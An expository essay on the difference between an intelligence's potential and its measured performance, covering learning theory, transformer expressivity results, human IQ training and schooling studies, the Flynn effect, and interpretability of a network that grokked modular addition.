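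If intelligence depended only on potential, a blank universal machine would be as intelligent as anything could be, because it can acquire any ability that any computer can have. A new laptop would be as intelligent as the best AI system that will ever run on a computer, and all universal machines would be equally intelligent, however they differ in practice.

The obvious reply is that the teacher then supplies all the skill. A blank machine can be taught noughts and crosses by giving it a table of the best move for each of MENACE's 287 positions. There are nine squares, so each entry takes at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits, and the whole table needs no more than about 910 bits. But whoever writes the table must already know the best move in every position. MENACE's operator supplied far less information, reporting only who had won.

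### Adding speed, chance and the teacher

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's account of potential ability partly answers this objection by considering how quickly and how probably a machine would attain an ability. If coin flips supplied the blank machine's input, the chance of producing that particular table would be about 1 in 10^274. Other programs would also play perfectly, but the chance of producing any of them would still be very small. If a technician installs the program, the chance is close to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore stress that potential depends on which environments the machine is likely to encounter, and they analyse the potential of environments as well as machines. Similarly, a child's potential to read depends on whether anyone is available to teach her.

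Speed matters even when success is certain. A universal machine could teach itself by trying every possible program in order of length and keeping the first that always wins or draws. With unlimited time, this search has the same maximum ability as any cleverer method. But at a billion programs a second, trying all 60-bit programs would take about 37 years, and every extra bit would double the time. Hernández-Orallo opens his chapter on cognitive development with a remark by the psychologist Charles Spearman, who had likened general intelligence to energy but came to think that "power", energy divided by time, was the better comparison.

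The kind of teaching a machine can use also matters. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) doubts that intelligence has been a useful notion for understanding people or machines. It proposes educability instead, a capacity to acquire and apply information, defined by the computational processes involved. Educability needs many more parameters than a Turing machine does, including the learner's policy on which sources to trust. A blank universal machine has no such policy and will run any program it is given, even one that loses every game.

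All three repairs distinguish the laptop from a good learner, but only by removing some of the ideal conditions. They therefore measure either learning efficiency or a ceiling within a budget, such as the best result a machine could reach in a year with an ordinary teacher. A ceiling within a budget is still useful, and is probably what most people mean when they say that a pupil has potential. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gives a related reason to distrust the blank machine as a model of mind. He thinks the blank-slate view, which he traces back to Aristotle, is probably wrong, as is the opposite view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs.

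### Can a learner improve without limit?

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of ability at which a program could keep improving itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical level universality, by analogy with universal computers. It is not the same as human-level intelligence. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could presumably build another like itself, but it wouldn't follow that the people or the machine could build a better one.

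Hall also distinguishes universality from speed. He calculated that, at the rate computers were then improving, a human-level program would run a thousand times faster than a person within ten years of its invention. It could read an average book in a second, take a university course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He admits that it is hard not to regard such a machine as more powerful than a human being. But if there were ideas that no human could ever grasp, speed alone would not enable the machine to grasp them.

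One argument against universality comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but Hall thinks they would never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they tried. Humans may also have a ceiling, though a higher one, since they learn fastest as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Another argument comes from the history of AI. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to open-ended learning, but then stopped making progress. Such failures gave rise to the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without bound. Hall also cited the near-disappearance of research on programs that write programs. That evidence is out of date, since language models now write a great deal of software, though this doesn't show that they can improve themselves indefinitely.

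The most general argument against universality concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner needs in order to go beyond its data. According to this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn, because fast learning needs strong assumptions and strong assumptions make some things harder to learn. This is true of the one-weight network, whose design rules out squares entirely. AIXI also has a strong bias, towards simple environments, but it rules out nothing that a computer could simulate, so the bias slows learning without limiting what AIXI can eventually learn. For example, an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than a simpler one starts at odds of about a million to one against. If each observation is twice as likely in the more complex environment, the two become equally probable after 20 observations.

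Hall makes a similar point on the other side, using Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which has the same weights as AIXI. Solomonoff's method finds any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and so no fixed level where improvement must stop. This shows only that the logic of learning doesn't impose a ceiling, since a particular machine can still run out of memory or time.

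Several of Hall's other arguments rely on analogy. No factory can build a complete copy of itself, but living cells do, so engineers' failure to do something doesn't prove it impossible. Evolution also searches blindly and builds on its results, and it might have been expected to stall at single-celled life, but it didn't. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians find other ways to represent one and get better at it with practice. Humans have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees but have affected the world incomparably more. Hall thinks this requires a difference in kind, such as an unlimited ability to learn.

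Hall considers the scientific community the most compelling case. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may cling to a mistaken assumption, but others can try different assumptions until one fits. He sees no upper bound on what science can learn, so he concludes that universality is possible and that we have at least one example of it. If a machine could match a human mind, a community of such machines could match science.

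The argument shows that a group can overcome limits that each of its members faces. It is weaker evidence that there is no ceiling, because we would also expect science to go a few centuries without reaching a distant one. The learner also changed over that time, as science gained members, instruments and libraries. This is more like adding weights to a network than training its existing ones. Hall suggests that the average individual may fall just short of universality, partly because research seems to require an IQ of about 140. This is speculation, since, as he acknowledges, IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

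### What a network could represent

The universal approximation theorems are the nearest thing to a proof that neural networks have unlimited potential. George Cybenko published one in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Roughly, the theorems show that a network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if it has enough units.

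Squares show how this works. Let each unit subtract a number from the input and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Three such units are enough for

output = max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 2).

For the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 1, 4 and 9, all correct. Between them it draws straight lines, so at 1.5 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.25, and its error is never more than 0.25 from 0 to 3. With thirty units spaced a tenth apart, the largest error falls to 0.0025. But the input 10 gives 44 instead of 100, because the guarantee covers only the range someone chose in advance.

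The theorems therefore apply to a whole family of networks, not to each network in it. A network with three units still has a limit, which engineers can raise only by building a larger network. The theorems show that good weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them or that a reasonable number of examples will be enough.

### Why no learner is best at everything

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, concern what a learner can infer about cases it hasn't seen. Suppose there are four possible inputs, and the right answer to each is either yes or no, which makes 16 possible rules. Whatever answers a teacher gives for three of the inputs, exactly two rules fit, and they disagree about the fourth. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every learner gets the fourth answer right half the time, which is no better than random guessing. Wolpert proved more generally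 that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible rules with equal weight.

Legg and Hutter's weights matter so much because the same data can fit more than one rule. Legg and Hutter discuss the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people would continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, for k from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. A learner that prefers simple rules would choose 10, and if simple rules really are more common, it will do better than a learner without that preference. AIXI is the best learner only relative to such an assumption.

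The no free lunch theorems assume that all rules are equally likely, which seems to be far from true in the real world. They therefore don't appear to prove that general intelligence is impossible, although people sometimes cite them as proof. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data tend to have simple structure and that neural networks are biased toward such structure. They found this bias even in untrained language models with random weights.

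The no free lunch theorems are also unrelated to the ceiling under ideal teaching. If the teacher gives the answers for all four inputs, no unseen cases are left, and a lookup table does as well as anything else. The theorems concern learning efficiency, meaning how much a network can work out from incomplete teaching, whereas universal approximation concerns how good a network could become.

### A transformer with room to write

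Large language models use a network design called the transformer, which reads text and predicts the next word or part of a word. It makes each prediction by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so a longer problem gives it more text to process but no more layers.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a long written list says which cups to swap, such as "second and fifth". The task is to work out where the ball ends up. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied what transformers can compute when the precision of their numbers is limited. Their results imply that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no choice of weights lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve this puzzle for lists of every length, so more training wouldn't make it possible.

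The puzzle becomes easy if the transformer may write down the ball's position after each swap, because each step then requires only the last position and the next swap, however long the list is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the benefit depends on how many steps the transformer may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for a thousand swaps), the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. These proofs make some technical assumptions about the transformer's design.

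More layers can replace some of the writing. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can handle problems of this kind if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length of the list then requires only a small, fixed number of extra layers. Other problems can't be solved without a lot of writing. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues worked out the minimum number of steps that a simplified type of transformer needs for a range of problems.

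A transformer therefore has no single ceiling. The same weights can have one limit when the model must answer immediately and a much higher one when it can write out intermediate steps. How much real language models gain from this has to be measured by experiment. With no limit on how much it writes, a suitable transformer can simulate a Turing machine step by step, so its ceiling is as high as the blank laptop's. As with the laptop, that ceiling doesn't tell us how well the transformer would learn from a real teacher.

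Teaching still helps such a network. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki studied a task in which a network is given a string of ones and zeros and has to determine whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, without being told which positions count. They proved that training on the final answers alone can require a very large number of updates. When the training also included the intermediate results, a one-layer transformer could learn the task in one update.

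## People who practise intelligence tests

Psychologists were asking whether a higher test score means higher intelligence decades before anyone trained a neural network. They can't look inside a person to measure intelligence, so they have had to rely on how people do on tests. Someone who works through a book of IQ puzzles will probably score higher on the next IQ test, but few psychologists would say the book made her more intelligent. It is harder to know what to conclude when the gain follows ten years of school.

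### Hebb's Intelligence A and B

Hans Eysenck's labels "Intelligence A" and "Intelligence B" go back to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. In the late 1930s Hebb tested patients in Montreal after a surgeon had removed parts of their brains to stop epileptic seizures. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes a man whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after he lost tissue from both frontal lobes. Another man, who had lost his right temporal lobe, did very well on language tests but scored below average on puzzles without words. Brain injury at birth, by contrast, lowered both verbal and non-verbal abilities.

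Hebb's explanation was that it takes more intellectual power to solve a new kind of problem than a familiar one. An adult who loses some of that power can keep the solutions already found, but a child with an early injury may never find them. In 1941 he therefore divided intellectual development into two parts. Intelligence A is "direct intellectual power", which grows as the brain matures, peaks around the beginning of adolescence and then slowly declines. Intelligence B is what this power has produced, such as lasting ways of seeing things and approaching problems. Hebb counted B as a real part of intelligence, so he didn't think people became less intelligent as soon as A began to decline.

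Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who spoke at the same conference, soon proposed a similar division. Fluid ability is a general ability to see relations between things, whether they are familiar or new. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that were originally formed through fluid ability but no longer depend on it. Cattell compared crystallised ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living animals once reached. When he sent Hebb a draft, Hebb replied that it duplicated his own hypothesis in other words. Brown, who read their letters, thinks the theory should be named after both men.

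A vocabulary test mostly measures crystallised ability. The best-known test of fluid ability is Raven's matrices. Each problem is a grid of abstract patterns with one missing, and the person picks the pattern that completes the grid.

Fluid ability is not quite the same as Hebb's Intelligence A, however. Cattell's student John Horn objected that Intelligence A was a physiological potential that no behaviour could measure, whereas people show fluid ability whenever they solve an unfamiliar problem. A Raven's score therefore measures what someone can do now, and is evidence of their potential only if people have had similar chances to develop.

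### Why nobody can observe potential

Cattell and two colleagues wrote a formula in 1941 for everything that contributes to a score on an intelligence test:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

P is the person's performance, G is inborn general ability, and dG is the environment's effect on that ability. The term c is how closely the person's upbringing matches the culture of the test, and t is familiarity with tests. The term f covers fatigue and similar changes in the ability itself, fv covers changes in effort, e covers chance errors, and K covers special abilities.

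Practising IQ puzzles raises t. If two girls both score 100, one may have more inborn ability and the other more practice, and we can't tell from the total which is which. A psychologist can let both girls rest and give them the same practice, which makes some of the terms more equal. But nobody can set the terms for experience to zero, because a newborn can't take the test and a child old enough to take it has already been learning for years.

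Potential would be hard to observe even without these complications, because it is a maximum. A test score shows that a person can do at least that well under the conditions of the test, but not how well she could have done after better teaching. Hebb later found that rats reared in an enriched home did better in his maze test than rats reared in laboratory cages. Someone who had tested only caged rats might have mistaken the effect of the cages for the limit of the species' ability.

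Psychologists have therefore looked for signs that a gain goes beyond the practised task. They check whether it transfers to tasks unlike the practised one, whether it persists, and whether it appears on the general factor, a statistical summary of what many different tests have in common.

### A practised score that rose alone

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to reason well, which suggested that training working memory might improve reasoning. The usual exercise is the dual n-back. A square keeps appearing in different places on a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the person responds whenever the position or the letter matches the one n steps earlier. With n = 2 and the letters K, P, K, R, P, R, they should respond to the second K and the second R, but not to the second P, which comes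 three steps after the first. The program raises n as the person improves.

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence in adults, and that more training raised it further. About 70 young adults took part, and roughly half of them trained. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the training groups practised for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and training explained 7 per cent of the variance in later intelligence scores. However, the comparison groups did no training of any kind, and people who train every day may try harder on the final test because they expect to have improved.

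Thompson, Waskom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better comparison in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013). Twenty young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, each about 40 minutes long. Nineteen others followed the same schedule but practised keeping track of moving objects, and 19 did no training. The table gives average scores before and after.

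| Test | n-back group | Tracking group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back accuracy (d′) | 1.09 → 2.60 | 1.14 → 1.38 | 1.15 → 1.41 |
| Speed of object tracking | 6.28 → 7.19 | 6.76 → 14.3 | 6.13 → 6.36 |
| Raven's matrices, out of 17 | 13.3 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| Vocabulary | 14.5 → 16.1 | 14.3 → 15.9 | 13.7 → 15.4 |

The quantity d′ measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches, and zero means they do no better than chance. For a person who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the n-back group's improvement is like going from about 71 per cent correct to 90 per cent.

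Before the training, n-back and Raven's matrices scores had a correlation of 0.50. The n-back group then improved its n-back score by 1.51, about three times the standard deviation of the participants' starting scores. If Raven's scores had risen with n-back scores at the rate the correlation suggests, the group would have gained about one and a half standard deviations on Raven's, or roughly three problems. Instead, its average Raven's score fell by a tenth of a problem.

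Among people who have never tried the n-back, scores correlate with performance on matrices, and a high score is evidence of something that helps with both. Twenty sessions of practice can produce the same high score in another way, perhaps through tricks for grouping letters. The score is then weaker evidence of anything else.

The other rows show why the comparison groups matter. Vocabulary scores rose by about the same amount in all three groups, so a researcher who tested only the n-back group could have concluded that the exercise taught people words. On Raven's, the n-back group didn't improve, but the untrained group declined. A researcher who compared only those two groups could therefore report an advantage for the n-back group of half a problem, or almost a quarter of a standard deviation. The advantage over the tracking group is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and neither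 difference is distinguishable from chance.

The participants whom Thompson and colleagues retested six months later had kept their gains on the practised tasks. The n-back training therefore had a lasting effect, but the gains did not transfer to other tasks.

### The dispute over small effects

With about 20 people in each group, Thompson and colleagues could have missed a small effect. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) also found no improvement in fluid intelligence after five weeks of dual n-back, but the study included only 57 adults. Detecting small effects requires pooling the results of many studies in a meta-analysis.

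Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training reliably improved performance on other working-memory tasks immediately afterwards. They found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic when trained groups were compared with control groups that had done some other activity. Studies with larger gains in working memory didn't have larger gains in these other abilities, although they should have if better working memory improved those abilities.

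*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that, in the meta-analysis, the average effect of n-back training on adults' reasoning was 0.15 standard deviations against active control groups and 0.26 against untrained ones. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these are about 2 and 4 points. But the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one reasoning test. In four of these studies, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, which is an extreme version of the half-problem advantage in the worked example.

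Other researchers read similar numbers more favourably. An earlier meta-analysis by Au and colleagues covered 20 studies of n-back training and found a small but statistically significant gain in fluid intelligence. *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective* (Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2016), a reply to critics, argues that the choice of control group doesn't explain the gain. Even if they are right, the disputed gain is only a few IQ points, while training greatly raises scores on the exercise itself.

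### What a year of school adds

School is a much longer and broader kind of training. More educated people have higher IQ scores on average, but this could be because education raises scores or because children with higher scores stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates, covering 615,812 people, from studies designed to separate these two explanations.

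| Research design | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for an earlier test score | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Uses a change in the school-leaving law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Uses the birthday cutoff for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

Studies that adjust for an earlier test compare people who had similar scores as children but different amounts of education. Studies of changes in the law examine what happens when governments make everyone stay in school longer. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory school in the 1960s, at different times in different places, and the young men affected scored about 3.7 points higher per extra year when they were tested for military service. Birthday-cutoff studies compare children born just before the cutoff for starting school with those born just after it, who are almost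 the same age but have had a year less of school.

The estimate of 5.2 points is the least informative about lasting intelligence, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no birthday-cutoff studies that had followed the children into adulthood. The gain in these studies was also larger on tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points), as one would expect if part of it came from teaching the content of the tests. But 3.8 points is still a large gain on tests of things that schools don't directly teach.

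*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines a different weakness in the estimate of 1.2 points. Suppose two eleven-year-olds both score 100, but one was unwell that day and would normally score 106. She is more likely to stay in education, and will probably score higher as an adult whether she stays or not. A researcher who treats the two children as equal will attribute the difference in their adult scores to her education. Allowing for this kind of error shrinks the estimated effect of higher education.

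The studies of changes in the law provide the strongest evidence, because a child's ability doesn't determine when a government acts. In those studies, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no sign that the gain faded between the ages of 18 and 71. In the studies that adjust for an earlier score, it fell from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. The gains from schooling therefore last better than those from most attempts to raise intelligence. We don't know whether the gains from successive years add up, so we can't multiply two points by twelve years of school to get a total.

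Schooling also passes a version of the transfer test, since it raises scores on reasoning and memory tests as well as on vocabulary. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests several explanations. School mainly teaches knowledge and skills, but these can include better strategies for remembering and reasoning, and skill at taking tests. School may also exercise working memory and reasoning more than most jobs open to teenagers. The explanation matters because getting better at taking tests would raise scores on many tests without making anyone a better thinker.

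### Looking for the gain on the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use a statistical method to extract a single general factor that accounts for much of this overlap. A test's loading measures how strongly its scores correlate with this factor. If one test has a loading of 0.8 and another 0.4, then raising the general factor by half a standard deviation should raise the first score by 0.4 standard deviations and the second by 0.2. A gain on vocabulary but not on reasoning doesn't fit this pattern.

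Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't apply this test, because most of their studies reported only separate test scores. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) had better data for it. Scotland had tested almost every eleven-year-old in the country in 1947, and 1,091 people from that age group took ten tests when they were about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models. Schooling affected scores only through the general factor in the first, through the general factor and some individual tests in the second, and through individual tests only in the third.

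The model in which schooling affected only individual tests fitted the data best. It linked schooling to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly a test of remembering stories. The other three, which tested short-term and working memory, showed no link. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that education had improved particular skills without raising general ability.

I would not rest much on this result alone, a reader might think, and there are good grounds for caution.

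All three models fitted the data well, and the best fitted only slightly better than the others. The two rounds of testing were nearly sixty years apart, so a general gain could have faded before the second. The researchers also had only one test from childhood, which isn't enough to measure how much each person's general factor had changed.

### Scores that rose for a century

Average IQ scores rose across whole populations during the twentieth century. James Flynn documented this in many countries in the 1980s, and psychologists now call it the Flynn effect. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses put the rise at about three points per decade. The rise was not steady, and scores have more recently fallen in several countries.

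Researchers measure the effect by giving the same test to people born in different years and comparing the averages, or by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test. Publishers set the average at 100 when they release each version, so if people score 105 on the old one and 100 on the new one, the population has gained about five points between the two releases.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took intelligence tests between the ages of 7 and 15. The data ran from 1957 to 1999 and covered three versions of the same test. Both methods showed rising scores, but the gains were not strictly proportional to the tests' loadings on the general factor. Tasks such as arranging blocks and pictures showed larger gains than their loadings predicted, and verbal tasks showed smaller ones. Earlier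 studies had disagreed about whether the gains fitted a rise in general ability. Giangrande and colleagues point out that the pattern of correlations between tests, which some of those studies relied on, doesn't directly show whether the average level of general ability has changed.

Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. At three points per decade, someone who was average in 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, which is around the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Flynn thought it absurd to say that half the population of 1900, who ran farms, businesses and governments, were intellectually disabled. In 1987 he concluded that the tests measured only something weakly related to intelligence. He argued that if intelligence had really risen as much as the scores, the countries with these gains should have been having an obvious cultural renaissance.

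He later gave a more favourable account, in books such as *What Is Intelligence?* He argued that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, which he called putting on "scientific spectacles". If you had asked someone in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common, they might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The earlier answer reflects an interest in what dogs are for rather than a lack of brainpower.

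Flynn therefore thought that whether people had become more intelligent depended on what the question meant. In his view, people had developed new mental skills for a world with a wider range of problems, but they weren't born with better brains than their ancestors. In Hebb's terms, this is mostly a rise in B. Genetic change is far too slow to explain the gains, but A may also have risen, because it includes maturation, and better nutrition and health may have improved how brains mature.

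### Testing people after teaching them

An ordinary test measures what people can do without help, while dynamic testing measures what they can do with some teaching. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic example in the 1930s. Two children can each solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old on their own. With hints and leading questions, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. Vygotsky thought this difference revealed something about their future development that the unaided test did not.

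Some dynamic tests consist of a test, a lesson and a second test. In others, the examiner gives a standard series of hints, each more explicit than the last, and counts how many the child needs. In a study in rural Tanzania, Robert Sternberg, Elena Grigorenko and colleagues taught schoolchildren strategies for tasks such as sorting and a game of twenty questions. Scores rose on average after less than an hour of instruction, and the correlation between scores before and after the lesson was only about 0.3. The first scores were therefore a poor guide to what the children could do after a little help, perhaps because many of them had never seen such tasks.

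Dynamic testing is the closest psychologists have come to measuring a person's maximum ability, but it still measures performance. A child's score after the lesson is a better lower limit on what she could achieve than her score before it, and it would probably rise with a second lesson or a better teacher. The number of hints she needs better reflects how efficiently she learns. Neither measures the best she could do after years of ideal teaching.

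The size of the improvement is also hard to measure. If chance typically moves each score by 3 points, it moves the difference between two scores by about 4.2 points (3 × √2). A child who starts with 19 out of 20 can gain only one point, however much she learns. A child with an unusually unlucky first score will tend to score higher the second time even if she learned nothing from the lesson.

### What carries over to networks

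Networks remove some of these difficulties. Nobody can test the same person at 18 both with and without her last two years of school, so researchers have to compare her with similar people. With a network, an engineer can copy the weights, train one copy and leave the other alone, so any difference between them comes from the training. The engineer can also reset the network to new random weights and train it again on different examples, or on the same examples in another order, to see how much of a result was due to chance.

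Researchers can also search a network's training examples for the questions on a test, whereas no psychologist can list every puzzle that a person has seen. But the search can miss reworded questions, which are harder to find than exact copies, and companies often don't let outsiders see their training data. Even a perfect search would find only the test's own questions. A network may still have practised thousands of problems just like them, whereas the n-back group had not practised the matrices.

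Transfer works well as a criterion for neural networks too, because testing it requires only a task that is unlike the training. Persistence is less useful, since a network with fixed weights will perform the same way in six months, however narrow its skill. It becomes informative only if the network keeps training, when learning a new task can erase its skill at an old one.

The general factor carries over least to neural networks. It comes from correlations among the test scores of people, who share a kind of brain and much of their upbringing. A person who can recite long lists of numbers backwards will usually reason better than average, but a few lines of ordinary computer code can reverse a list of any length and do nothing else. Before treating a network's score on a human intelligence test as a sign of general ability, researchers would have to show that the test predicts other abilities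 in networks too. Even in people, a score can stop predicting other abilities after practice, as it did for Thompson and colleagues' participants after just 20 sessions.

Copying and resetting a network do not reveal its maximum ability either. Even if a thousand training runs fail at a task, different examples or a longer run might succeed. A short proof settled the question for the one-weight network and squares. Without such a proof, repeated failures leave a network's maximum ability as uncertain as a person's.

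## Small networks whose learning can be watched from inside

If a neural network is small enough, researchers can work out its method from its weights, whereas a psychologist has to infer a person's method from her answers. By doing this for copies of the network saved throughout training, they can compare when an ability formed with when a test first detected it. They have done so for a network that learned to add and for one that learned to draw coloured circles. In both, something important changed inside the network well before its test score did.

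### Correct answers long after memorising

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 makes 130, which is one full circuit plus 17, so the answer is 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

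Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on parts of tables like this one. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. Their best-known result is for division modulo 97 rather than addition, with half the table as training examples. The network got almost all of these right in under 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing (about 1 per cent) until around step 100,000, then improved until it was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay by dividing the time the network takes to generalise by the time it takes to learn the training examples, which here gives about a thousand.

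Power and colleagues set up that run to show how late generalisation can begin. In most of their other experiments they used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as many examples to generalise as it did with most other changes to the training method. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough. With more examples, scores on training and unseen examples rose more or less together.

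The network had to train for much longer when it had fewer examples. When it trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a harder table, each percentage point fewer raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, a network trained on 25 per cent of the entries would need between five and eight times as many steps as one trained on 30 per cent. Whether such a network learns efficiently therefore depends on whether we measure its experience by the number of different examples or the number of training steps.

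### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind had learned. They trained a single-layer transformer on about 3,830 sums, 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other sums approached 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

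The network turns numbers into angles, like a dial whose hand moves 14/113 of a full turn for every 1 in the number. The number 50 moves the hand six full turns plus 70.1 degrees, and 80 moves it nine full turns plus 328.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 38.2 degrees. The number 17 also leaves the hand at 38.2 degrees, so adding angles handles the wrap-around automatically.

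The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it has to combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

With A = 70.1 and B = 328.1 degrees, these give about 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer. If an answer has the angle C on the dial, its score is

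cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C,

which is 1 when the angles match exactly. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps on this dial make almost a complete turn. One dial can't reliably tell them apart, so the network uses five, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores. The table shows what happens to four candidate answers if every dial counts equally.

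| Answer | Dial 14 | Dial 35 | Dial 41 | Dial 42 | Dial 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores above 33, so the right one has the highest score by a clear margin. Nobody programmed trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues found the method by examining its weights and internal activity. This is safer than relying on a model's own explanation, because a language model can describe its own arithmetic wrongly.

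One piece of evidence that the network works this way is that a sum of these cosine scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its outputs. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five dials, which they call key frequencies, from the outputs, the network performed much worse. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, its loss, a measure of error, fell by 70 per cent.

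### What changed before the test score

Nanda and colleagues then used two new measures to examine earlier stages of training. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training sums after they remove the key frequencies from its outputs. Removing them should raise the error if the network is using the dials, but should have little effect if it has merely memorised the sums. Restricted loss is the error when they keep only the key frequencies.

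| Epochs | Error on training sums | Error on unseen sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The rise in excluded loss shows that between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the network gradually went from relying on memorised answers to the training sums to computing them. The two scores that researchers normally watch barely moved during those 8,000 epochs, so anyone looking only at them could reasonably have decided that the network had finished learning and stopped the run.

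The network still answered unseen sums poorly because the memorised solution, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise, interfered with the general method. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so once it works well, weight decay removes what the network had memorised. The test score jumps during this final stage, when most of the general method is already in place.

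The network's trained ability to add, measured on unseen sums, rose at around epoch 10,000, but the method behind that ability had been forming since about epoch 1,400. Someone with only the test curve might look for the cause of the improvement just before the jump, and would miss most of it. The internal measures did not help predict the jump, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network and so could calculate both losses only after training. They also had no general way to tell when such a jump would come.

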